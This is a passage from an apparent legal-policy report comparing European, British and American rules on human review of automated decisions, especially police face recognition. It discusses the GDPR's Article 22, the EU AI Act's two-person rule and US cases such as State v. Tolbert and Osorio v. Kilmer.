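A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer insufficiently creditworthy. The judges held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have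 led to a different result.

If a company regards some of the information as a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

Such an explanation can expose errors that a reviewer would miss. Someone who learns that an unpaid bill lowered their score may know that the bill belonged to a previous tenant, while the official reviewing the file sees only the bill. The affected person is therefore a useful additional check, because they know things that the system's data doesn't include, provided that the explanation arrives before the agency has taken the money.

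The directive gives suspects much less. Its list of what a person may ask the police to disclose includes the data and their source, but not the logic of an automated decision. States can also restrict access to avoid obstructing an investigation. Pat would in any case learn little from a description of how the software compares faces. It would help Pat's lawyer far more to see the probe image and to know that Bob scored almost as well.

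The GDPR gives people a right to learn about the logic behind a decision "at least in those cases" where the decision is automated within the meaning of Article 22. If an official was meaningfully involved, an agency can argue that it owes no such explanation. A benefit claimant whose case an official reviewed badly, but more than nominally, may then have weaker rights to information than one whose case nobody reviewed.

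### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to EU data law called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would make Article 22 state when solely automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. They would also loosen the contract exception, so that a company could treat automation as necessary even if a person could have made the same decision.

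AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a move away from the general ban. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, feared that automation would become the default in employment, credit and access to services. EDRi (2026) warned that human intervention could become a formality.

The looser contract exception would have mattered little for coercive action, because the state does not fine or detain people under a contract. The change from a right to a permission could have mattered more. The three exceptions would have stayed, but the CJEU relied partly on the present wording when it found a prohibition in principle, and an agency's lawyers would have argued that the legislature meant to soften that prohibition.

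The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, must both agree to the proposal. Early in 2026 the Council's negotiators dropped the change to Article 22, and EDRi welcomed the deletion in its *Assessment of the first draft*. The EU's data protection authorities issued a joint opinion on the whole package in February, which the negotiators took into account in their next draft.

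That draft brought back a smaller change. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, the new text keeps Article 22 as a right and retains the prohibition with limited exemptions. The looser test for contracts remains in the preamble, under which a decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to take it. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft of 21 May, contains the same clarification. It leaves any matching changes to the Law Enforcement Directive until after the new regulation is adopted, so Article 11 stays as it is for now.

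The governments had expected to agree in June, but a group led by Germany asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech industry association AAVIT. In the same week, two committees of the Parliament published a joint draft report. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes it as largely preserving the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier parliamentary draft had proposed.

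The Council announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the position's contents on personal data, cookies and AI training, but does not mention Article 22. The May draft shows what the governments were considering five months earlier, and the wording may have changed since. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Rudl expects the Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides can negotiate a final text. Until they adopt one, the existing Article 22 applies.

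### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act puts the regulators' idea into statute but does not define "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations specifying when involvement counts as meaningful, subject to a vote in Parliament. A future government could use that power to require more of reviewers or to accept a fairly minimal procedure.

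The larger change is that a British agency may now automate a significant decision as long as it has a lawful basis for using the data and provides safeguards, whereas an EU agency may do so only if one of the three exceptions applies. The British agency must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older, stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. A British agency could therefore automate demands for repayment of overpaid benefits without a law specifically authorising it, unless benefits rules require an official to decide.

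British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it does not bind them because the CJEU decided it after Britain had left the EU. The new wording refers to human involvement "in the taking of the decision", and a court would still have to work out whether that decision is the score or what an official later does with it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh and interpret a system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the system. If they routinely agree with it and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, the ICO may treat the decisions as solely automated. In its audit materials, the ICO suggests a kind of mystery shopping, in which an organisation gives reviewers deliberately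 misleading data to see whether they disagree with the result. This would measure the error-catch rate, which neither the Act nor the GDPR requires anyone to know. The ICO wrote this guidance under the old law and committed in June 2025 to updating its advice on automated decisions.

Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 set separate rules for the police. Previously, a force could make a solely automated decision with significant adverse effects only if a law required or authorised it. Now it needs such a law, or the person's explicit consent, only if the decision relies on sensitive data. Biometric data that identify a person are sensitive, so an automated arrest based on Pat's face match would still need legal authority, but a decision based on a risk score built from addresses and past arrests might not.

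The safeguards for suspects also have exemptions. A force need not inform the person, hear from them or offer human intervention if that would prejudice an investigation, public security, national security or other people's rights. This lets the police avoid alerting a suspect. If the force uses an exemption, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person has no part in that review and may not know about it, and it can happen after the force has acted on the decision.

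Arrest law, like data protection law, limits automated arrests. A British constable who arrests without a warrant must personally suspect the person, on reasonable grounds. The House of Lords held in *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996) that a superior's order does not provide those grounds and that the officer needs some information of their own. But the Court of Appeal accepted in *Hough v Chief Constable of Staffordshire* (2001) that an entry on the Police National Computer can be enough, so the officer's suspicion may come from a database.

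British judges have been more sceptical of human checks when deciding whether a police force has examined its software. South Wales Police used live face recognition in public places, and an officer looked at each match before anyone intervened. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the officer's check did not excuse the force from finding out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges observed that people also make mistakes, particularly when they identify faces.

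## The EU AI Act: two reviewers, bans and exemptions for police

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of some systems even when an official makes the final decision. Most of the safeguards for automated decisions in data protection law do not apply in that case. The Act's duties apply to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including identifying people remotely by their faces, assessing whether someone is likely to commit a crime, granting or reclaiming public benefits, and examining asylum claims.

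The search that named Pat would be high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, cite comparing a suspect's picture with a police database as an example of remote identification from recorded images. The Act's bans already apply, but its duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest.

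### Who builds the check and who carries it out

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the authority that uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

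Reviewers can be aware of a bias and still be swayed by it. A company could supply a manual that warns about over-reliance and a screen with a "reject" button, and argue that it had done what Article 14 requires. A regulator could reply that oversight is not effective if reviewers miss most of the wrong matches. Article 14 sets no numerical standard that either side could cite. Langer and colleagues note that it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers have recognised their own automation bias.

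*Article 26*, in the same European Commission edition, sets out the duties of deployers, such as police forces and benefits agencies. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

An agency would therefore break the rules if it gave the "confirm" button to an untrained clerk who had no power to refuse. But if a trained officer with full authority confirms every match without looking, the agency can still show that it appointed a suitable reviewer, and the company can show that it supplied the required controls. The two articles regulate whether a reviewer is able to reach a different result much more closely than whether the reviewer tries to.

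Neither article mentions time, though "necessary support" could include it. The Commission's guidelines quote advice from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, that employers should not encourage uncritical acceptance of a system's output through time pressure, burdensome procedures or damage to people's careers. The guidelines do not bind courts, and this passage concerns live face recognition.

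### The two-person rule

For remote biometric identification, Article 14(5) also bars the authority from taking any "action or decision" based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

This requirement covers more than the data protection rules, which apply only to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. Putting Pat's picture in a lineup is arguably an action based on the identification. If so, two people would have to check the match before the witness saw any photographs.

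The Act does not define "separately". On a strict reading, the second person must reach a verdict without knowing the first person's. On a looser reading, each person must examine the match and record a verdict, but the second may see that a colleague has already confirmed it.

The strict reading fits the purpose better, because a reviewer who starts from a colleague's "yes" has a reason to stop looking, but the Act's preamble gives more support to the looser reading. The recital on this rule, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, calls it an "enhanced human oversight requirement" and allows the system's operator to be one of the two people. It also says that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatic log entries may be enough to record the separate checks. A police force could reasonably argue that it had complied if its log showed two names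 and two clicks a few seconds apart.

The difference could be large because a second analyst who copies the first catches no further errors, as in the worked example of 1,000 face searches. The rule also leaves open what the two people must examine. They could check whether Pat was in hospital on the night of the robbery, or just compare the same two photographs.

### The exemption for police and border authorities

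The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. Those fields include nearly every use of face recognition that can lead to arrest, detention or removal. A supermarket allowed to use face recognition against known shoplifters would not be exempt, even though its staff can do much less to Pat than the police can.

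There is a reasonable case for some exemption. When a live camera picks out a face in a crowd, the person may be gone before a second officer can check the match. A small border post may have only one trained officer on duty at night. These constraints could justify letting one officer approve a brief stop, with a second check before an arrest. They do not justify exempting a detective who has a still from a shop camera and several days to work on it.

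The Act does not limit the exemption to urgent cases. It requires a legal basis, so a police chief could not waive the rule in an internal memo, but it sets no test for what is disproportionate. A national parliament could try to exempt every police search. Governments must notify the Commission of laws that permit live face recognition by police, but Article 14(5) does not require them to do the same for laws that remove the second reviewer. To find out which countries have used the exemption, a researcher would have to check each country's police and immigration laws.

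Article 26 would still require a police force with an exemption to have a competent person oversee the system. That person could be the analyst who ran the search.

### Searching recorded footage

Article 26(10) covers the use of remote identification systems on recorded material. Police who use such a system in a criminal investigation for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted person must request authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. The authorisation can come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. If the request is rejected, the police must stop using the system for that search and delete the data linked to it.

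However, police need no authorisation for the *initial* identification of a potential suspect, as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The robbery video would probably satisfy that condition, so the detective could run the search that produces Pat's name without authorisation. The detective would need authorisation to then search a month of footage from the railway station for Pat's face.

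This makes sense as a protection of privacy, because tracing a known person through a month of footage reveals far more about their life than a single search does. It offers little protection against mistaken identity, because police need no approval for the search that turns an innocent person into a suspect. Even where authorisation is required, the court decides whether police may search, not whether the face they find belongs to the right person.

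The record-keeping rules may help Pat more, because police must record each use in the case file, and a defence lawyer with access to the file could then learn that the case began with a face search. Forces must also report annually to the regulators on their use of these systems, but Article 26(10) does not require them to count wrong matches or matches that reviewers rejected.

### Live cameras

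Article 5 bans police from using live remote identification in public places, with exceptions for finding specific victims and missing people, preventing specific threats such as a terrorist attack, and locating or identifying suspects in certain serious crimes. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law permitting them.

A police force in such a country must assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system before using it. A court or an independent administrative authority must also authorise each use, though in an emergency the force can begin first and apply within 24 hours. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation would not be independent enough. Article 26(10), which covers searches of recorded footage, does not use the word "independent", so a country might let a body closer to the police approve those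 searches.

Under the guidelines, the force should also plan its human review in advance by describing in its assessment how staff will interpret an alert, what the person who verifies it will do, and how the force will train them. This requires more than clicking a confirm button, but a written procedure does not show how often officers will follow it.

### What "solely" leaves open

For both live and recorded identification, the Act forbids basing a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, such as an arrest, "solely" on the system's output.

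In data protection law, "solely" mainly concerns whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. If it means the same here, an analyst's careful comparison of two photographs might be enough to make Pat's arrest lawful under this rule. The word could instead concern the evidence, in which case the police would need evidence against Pat besides the match.

The Commission leans towards the second reading. Its guidelines give the example of a person who is arrested and imprisoned because of a face recognition match "without any further checks". Under the guidelines, this ban applies in addition to the human oversight that Article 14 requires. The Commission suggests checking, for example, whether the person was somewhere else at the time, which goes beyond confirming the match.

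This is the most demanding reading of "solely" in European law on automated decisions, and it would bring the Act closer to Detroit's rule that police need independent evidence before an arrest. But it comes from non-binding guidance on live cameras. A court would probably read the nearly identical wording on recorded footage the same way, though it does not have to.

Even under the Commission's reading, it is unclear how much the police need beyond the output. If an eyewitness also picks Pat from a lineup, that is a further check, so the arrest would no longer rest solely on the output. Detroit does not accept the combination of an output and a lineup, but the AI Act does not address it. A detective could also cite something trivial, such as Pat living in the same city as the robber.

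The EU's highest court has required more of human reviewers in a case about airline passenger data rather than face recognition. *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) concerned a system that screens passengers for possible involvement in terrorism and serious crime. The directive behind that system bans adverse decisions based solely on automated processing. According to the Commission's summary, the court required a person to review each positive match individually, using objective criteria, to identify false positives and prevent discrimination. When reviewers must apply stated criteria to each case, others can later check their work.

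### Predicting who will commit a crime

Article 5 also bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. "Solely" refers to what the assessment is based on, so a human reviewer's approval does not make a prohibited score lawful.

The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment which is *already* based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. An officer who has evidence that two people tried to buy guns for a robbery may therefore use software to help assess their involvement, but may not decide whom to suspect by starting with a list of names ranked by age, nationality and address. The Commission recognises that other facts might also take a system outside the ban, but they must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so that an agency cannot avoid the ban by adding a token piece of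 evidence.

Like Detroit's evidence rule, this rule is easier to check than a duty to review carefully, because an inspector can look in the file for facts the officer recorded before running the software.

One of the Commission's examples weakens that order. Under it, software may classify behaviour in a crowd as suspicious if a person meaningfully assesses the classification before anyone acts. The software then picks out the supposedly objective fact, and its alert may lead the officer to see a threat in the footage. A judge who later reviewed the case would need the footage as well as the officer's account.

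The ban also covers only predictions about people, not places, so police can still use software to decide where to patrol. It applies to crimes but not administrative offences. A system that looks for irregularities in tax returns, without predicting crimes, would usually fall outside it. A system like Michigan's MIDAS might also fall outside it if it led to administrative penalties. The Act's separate ban on social scoring could still apply if that system used irrelevant personal data.

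### An explanation after the decision

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right to an explanation applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so it helps a benefit claimant whose case an official reviewed badly and who may have no such right under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. An agency would struggle to explain what the system contributed if it could report only that "an officer confirmed the result", so it would need a record of what the software produced and what the officer did with it.

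EU or national law can restrict the right, and police laws often limit what suspects may learn during an investigation. The right also arises only once the authority has made a decision, so Pat could use an explanation to challenge an arrest but not to prevent it.

### What applies now

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has delayed almost everything else described here. This law, which is separate from the proposal to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed Articles 14 and 26 but did not change their wording or that of Article 86.

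| Rule | New high-risk system | Older system in public use, design unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5: bans and conditions for live identification | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 26: oversight, two reviewers, recorded footage | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 |
| Article 86: explanation | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute | Open to dispute |

The 2030 deadline lets police forces keep using their existing systems for years before they have to comply. The Omnibus applies the grace period to a type and model of system, not to each copy. If a company sells one copy of a face search product before December 2027, a police force could buy the same product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply, as long as its design had not changed significantly. Some large EU databases for borders and migration have until the end of 2030.

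The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The Omnibus postponed only part of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so an agency could argue that nobody can use the right before then.

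For now, a police force that searches recorded footage must follow national law and the Law Enforcement Directive's rule on solely automated decisions, but not the AI Act's two-person rule. The Act does impose a training duty, which originally required organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. The Omnibus replaced this with a duty to take measures that support such understanding, and states that organisations need not guarantee any particular level.

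Lawmakers justified the delay partly by citing late technical standards. European standards bodies have been drafting one on logging, transparency and human oversight. If a provider follows an officially recognised standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If the standard requires only a warning and a reject button, regulators will find it hard to demand more of companies. If it requires tests with planted errors, providers will have to find out whether people using the product can catch mistakes.

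That presumption covers the system's design, not how a police force staffs its reviews. Much about staffing will depend on guidance. The Omnibus added Article 26 to the list of provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The Commission's recent drafts deal with transparency and which systems are high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. Spain's AI regulator has already written a *Human Oversight Guideline* (AESIA) on Article 14, but it cannot decide for the rest of the EU whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer.

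## American law: probable cause, state statutes and police policy

The United States has no general law requiring a person to check an algorithm's output before the state acts on it. Americans who challenge an arrest or search based on a face match usually argue that the police had too little evidence, or that they misled the judge who signed the warrant. Both arguments rest on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures and allows warrants only on probable cause. Whether there was probable cause depends on the strength of the evidence, regardless of how carefully a person reviewed the match.

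### Probable cause and what the judge knows

Probable cause requires less proof than a conviction. For a search, the usual test is whether there is "a fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place (quoted in *State v. Tolbert*, an Ohio appeals court opinion; Calabrese, 2025). For an arrest, the facts must give a reasonable officer grounds to believe that the person committed a crime.

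The US Supreme Court has declined to define this standard as a percentage. In the worked example of 1,000 face searches, 57% of the people named to the detective were offenders. That might sound like a fair probability, but a detective with a single match does not know the figure, and the report naming Pat does not include it.

The judge usually knows even less, because they see only the affidavit, an officer's sworn statement of the evidence. In *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge that statement. The defendant must first make a substantial showing that the officer included something false, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that the warrant depended on it. The court then holds a hearing. If the defendant proves on the balance of probabilities that the falsehood was knowing or reckless, the court removes the false material and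 decides whether the rest amounts to probable cause. If it does not, the warrant is void and prosecutors cannot use the evidence found in the search.

Omitting a fact can also count as a false statement. Under the Ohio cases that Calabrese cites, the officer must have intended to mislead the judge or recklessly disregarded the risk of doing so, and the omitted fact must be one that would have defeated probable cause.

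"Reckless" here means that the officer had serious doubts about the truth of the claim. This standard is poorly suited to automation bias, because the more uncritically an officer accepts a match, the harder it is to prove that the officer had serious doubts. A written warning on the search report helps the defendant, because the officer then has to explain why it raised no doubts.

Judges can act on an officer's disclosure that AI helped write a report. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes an Arizona case in which the arresting officer had used an AI tool to help write the report. The judge found no probable cause and released the suspect. A judge who cannot tell which statements in such a report come from the officer's own observation has less reason to rely on them, even if they are true.

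### "An identification" in Cleveland

In *State v. Tolbert*, much depended on one word in an affidavit. In February 2024 a gunman in Cleveland shot a man, who later died at home. A street camera recorded the shooting, but the footage was too unclear to identify anyone, according to *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025), a case summary by the ACLU of Ohio, a civil liberties group that supports the defendant.

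Six days later, detectives watching a live camera saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothing and walk leave the area of 403 East 152nd Street and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to a regional police intelligence centre. The centre ran the stills through Clearview AI, a face recognition product that searches pictures gathered from the internet. The search returned eight photographs, two of them of Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives then learned that Tolbert was on parole at an apartment at 403 East 152nd Street.

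In the affidavit, Detective Michael Legg wrote that police had "received an identification" of the suspect through the centre. He did not mention face recognition, the other candidates, or the notice on the results telling investigators to treat them as leads and verify them independently. The centre's email had called Tolbert only a "likely match", according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). A judge signed the warrant. The gunman had worn dark Adidas clothes, and officers found a black Adidas tracksuit and a pistol.

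In January 2025 the trial judge excluded the evidence, comparing the centre's information to a tip from an anonymous informant. The appeals court reversed that decision in September 2025 because the trial judge had never ruled on whether the affidavit contained false or misleading statements. It sent the case back without deciding whether a face match can supply probable cause. In January 2026 the trial judge found that Legg's affidavit included statements that were deliberately false or reckless, and that the rest did not justify a search. The judge excluded the evidence again, and prosecutors appealed three days later.

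The defence has a good argument about the word "identification". The ACLU compares the affidavit with one in *Pinkney v. Meadville*, a Pennsylvania case in which an officer wrote that a witness had "recognized" a suspect, when the witness had said that the suspect looked an awful lot like the attacker. A federal court held that the officer's wording was misleading.

Clearview's notice also forbids using the results in any court filing. The trial judge held that this covers warrant applications, but prosecutors disagree. This is a weaker defence argument, because judges often issue warrants on hearsay that would be inadmissible at trial, and a company's notice cannot change the meaning of probable cause.

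It is harder to decide whether the match made any difference. The software compared Tolbert with the man in the shop, not with the gunman. Detectives connected those two men by their build, hair, clothes and walk, so Tolbert could be innocent even if the match was correct. But police had watched the man from the shop leave and re-enter 403 East 152nd Street without relying on the software. Prosecutors can argue that this observation justified a search whatever the man's name was. Tolbert's lawyers reply that no camera showed the gunman entering that building on the night of the shooting, and that one camera showed the gunman entering number 363.

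Legg testified that detectives compared the shop stills with other pictures of Tolbert to verify the match. That comparison, like a review by a second face examiner, could confirm who went to the shop but could not establish who fired the gun.

Tolbert could challenge the warrant only because prosecutors eventually disclosed the search. A *Washington Post* investigation cited by the ACLU reviewed records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that face recognition had been used. A defendant who doesn't know about the search has no reason to ask for a *Franks* hearing.

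### Suing after a wrongful arrest

Excluding evidence helps defendants whom the state is still prosecuting. It doesn't help innocent people whose charges prosecutors have dropped, so they have to sue. Section 1983, a federal civil rights law, lets people sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. The main obstacle is qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a clearly established right that a reasonable official would have known about.

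A judge's approval of the warrant also helps an officer who is sued. The Supreme Court held in *Messerschmidt v. Millender* (2012) that such approval is the clearest indication that an officer acted reasonably, though not a conclusive one. A judge who approves a warrant without much thought can therefore make it harder for the arrested person to win. An officer who misled the judge cannot rely on the approval in the same way.

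*Osorio v. Kilmer* is the clearest American ruling so far on an arrest based on a match alone. Police in Florence, Kentucky, were looking for someone who had tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Face recognition returned two candidates, one of them Alain Vizcay Osorio. The police arrested him, and a grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges) indicted him. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the cheque. Reports differ on the date of the arrest; ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) gives 2024.

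Osorio sued Detective Ryan Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. According to his complaint, the department's policy treated face recognition only as a source of leads, and Kilmer failed to verify the identity. Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone committed a crime. He also found good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained a warrant if he had fully explained how he had settled on Osorio. This applies the reasoning of *Franks* to a lawsuit for damages.

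Meredith denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage. The right not to be arrested without probable cause existed long before face recognition software. If plaintiffs had to find an earlier ruling specifically about face recognition, almost every officer would be immune, because courts have decided so few of these cases.

The department's policy matters mainly as evidence of what Kilmer knew. Breaking a police policy does not by itself violate the Constitution, but a detective who has read that a match is only a lead will struggle to claim that it seemed conclusive. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers police departments a model policy with a similar rule that face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause".

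The indictment could have ended the lawsuit, because an indictment normally establishes probable cause in the federal courts that cover Kentucky, Michigan and Ohio. There is an exception for some cases in which the officer's own false statements led to the indictment. A grand jury usually hears only the prosecution's evidence. Osorio's case went before a detective, a judge and a grand jury, but the judge and the grand jury depended on what investigators told them, so neither provided much of an independent check.

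On a motion to dismiss, the judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true. Meredith decided that the arrest was unconstitutional if Kilmer had nothing but the match, and did not decide whether that was so. The two sides can now collect evidence, after which Kilmer can ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial when there is no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. He can raise immunity again at that point. Other judges may find the opinion persuasive, but a trial court's ruling does not bind them.

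Another case from the same federal district shows how a similar claim can fail later. A man arrested for murder in Lexington argued that a detective had left out important information, including that the victim's sister suspected someone else of the killing. According to lexingtonky.news' *Lexington detective wins dismissal in suit over 2022 murder arrest*, the court assumed those claims were true but still ruled for the detective, because the rest of the evidence supported probable cause.

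Porcha Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit detective, LaShauntia Oliver, also failed at summary judgment. After a carjacking in January 2023, a police face search on an image from a petrol station's video led to a 2015 arrest photograph of Woodruff. The victim then picked Woodruff from a photo lineup that included the same photograph. Oliver obtained a warrant, and police arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. Prosecutors later dropped the criminal case.

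The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) urged the court to let Oliver's lawsuit go to trial. In August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver. She acknowledged in her opinion, which the ACLU quotes in its Tolbert brief, that today's face searches "may be fundamentally unreliable" because of flaws in the technology and mistakes by its users.

Woodruff's case differs from the one Osorio alleges because an eyewitness had also picked her. Courts in that region generally treat an eyewitness's identification as enough for probable cause unless the officer has reason to doubt it. In the worked example, however, a lineup built around a lookalike raised the share of offenders only from 57% to 62%. A face search plus a lineup can satisfy the Constitution, although Detroit's rules now reject that combination. The word "uncorroborated" in Meredith's ruling may therefore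 limit its protection to people against whom the police have no other evidence.

Many cases never produce a ruling. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to settle with Randal Reid. Settlements compensate people, but they do not establish the law that later plaintiffs need to overcome qualified immunity. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* covers the lawsuit over Jason Killinger's arrest in Reno. According to the complaint, the officer testified that the match required corroboration and had none.

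### Risk scores at sentencing

Judges who use risk scores at sentencing face a different rule, because a court has already convicted the person. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case on the COMPAS score, Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He argued that he could not challenge his score because its formula was a trade secret.

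The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the score must warn judges that its maker keeps the method secret, that the score is based on group data, and that some studies have raised concerns about its treatment of minorities.

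Requiring a judge to give reasons independent of the score resembles a corroboration rule, but it is easier to satisfy. The judge can nearly always cite the seriousness of the offence or the person's record, even when the score changed the decision. Under a corroboration rule, a detective needs further evidence, such as phone records or DNA, which a longer explanation cannot supply.

### State laws on face recognition

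Several states have passed face recognition laws that go further than the Constitution. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) surveys these laws, including rules on probable cause and rules that limit the use of face recognition to serious or violent crimes. The laws in Washington, Colorado and Maryland illustrate the difference between requiring a person to review a match and requiring other evidence.

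Washington's law, passed in 2020, requires state and local agencies to provide "meaningful human review" when they use face recognition to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It defines this as review or oversight by one or more people who have had the required training and have "the authority to alter the decision under review". The training must cover what the software can and cannot do and how to interpret its output.

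Washington's statutory definition covers the reviewer's competence and authority, but not the time or information available to them, and it does not require them to use that competence or authority. European regulators expect a reviewer to consider the relevant data, so Washington's definition is narrower than their guidelines, although unlike the guidelines it is binding law.

Washington also forbids police to use a face recognition result as the sole basis for probable cause in a criminal investigation. Colorado copied much of this approach in 2022, including the definition of meaningful human review and the ban on relying only on a match.

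Maryland's 2024 law requires police to have additional, independently obtained evidence before they can use a facial recognition match to establish probable cause or a positive identification. It also limits face searches to certain crimes and bars officers from telling a witness before a lineup that software picked out the suspect.

| Rule | Who must review the match? | What else do police need? |
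|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | No reviewer specified | Enough evidence overall for probable cause |
| Washington | Someone trained, with authority to change the decision | Something besides the match |
| Colorado | Someone trained, with authority to change the decision | Something besides the match |
| Maryland | Trained staff | Additional, independently obtained evidence |
| Detroit police policy | Two examiners and a supervisor | Independent, reliable evidence; a lineup is not enough |

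Suppose Pat's face match leads to a lineup, and the witness picks Pat. Under Washington's wording, police can argue that the match is no longer the sole basis for the arrest. Pat's lawyer has a better argument in Maryland, because Pat was in the lineup only because of the match, so the witness's choice arguably was not "independently obtained." A court would still have to decide what that phrase means, and Maryland's legislature did not rule out lineups as expressly as Detroit's police did.

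A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech. Under such a law, judges as well as detectives would apply the limit, especially if police had to disclose the match in the warrant application. Otherwise, a judge who reads only that police "received an identification" cannot know that the limit applies.

Jones proposes requiring a warrant for the face search itself. This would protect privacy and could prevent some unnecessary searches. But like the authorisation rules in the EU's AI Act, it would not require anyone to check whether the resulting match is right.

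### Federal agencies and Mobile Fortify

State laws on face recognition generally do not govern federal agents. The main federal policy on AI is M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It applies stricter rules to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that have legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if an official oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the rules by having someone approve the output, as agencies sometimes can under European data protection law.

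Agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their likely effects, monitor them, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. People affected should have a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply. After that, they must stop using any system that does not meet the requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. But the memorandum sets no standard for how many errors the overseers must catch and does not give individuals a right to sue.

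A September 2023 directive barred Department of Homeland Security (DHS) officers from using a face recognition match as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement action, and required a person to review the match first. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that DHS had quietly removed its department-wide limits on face recognition.

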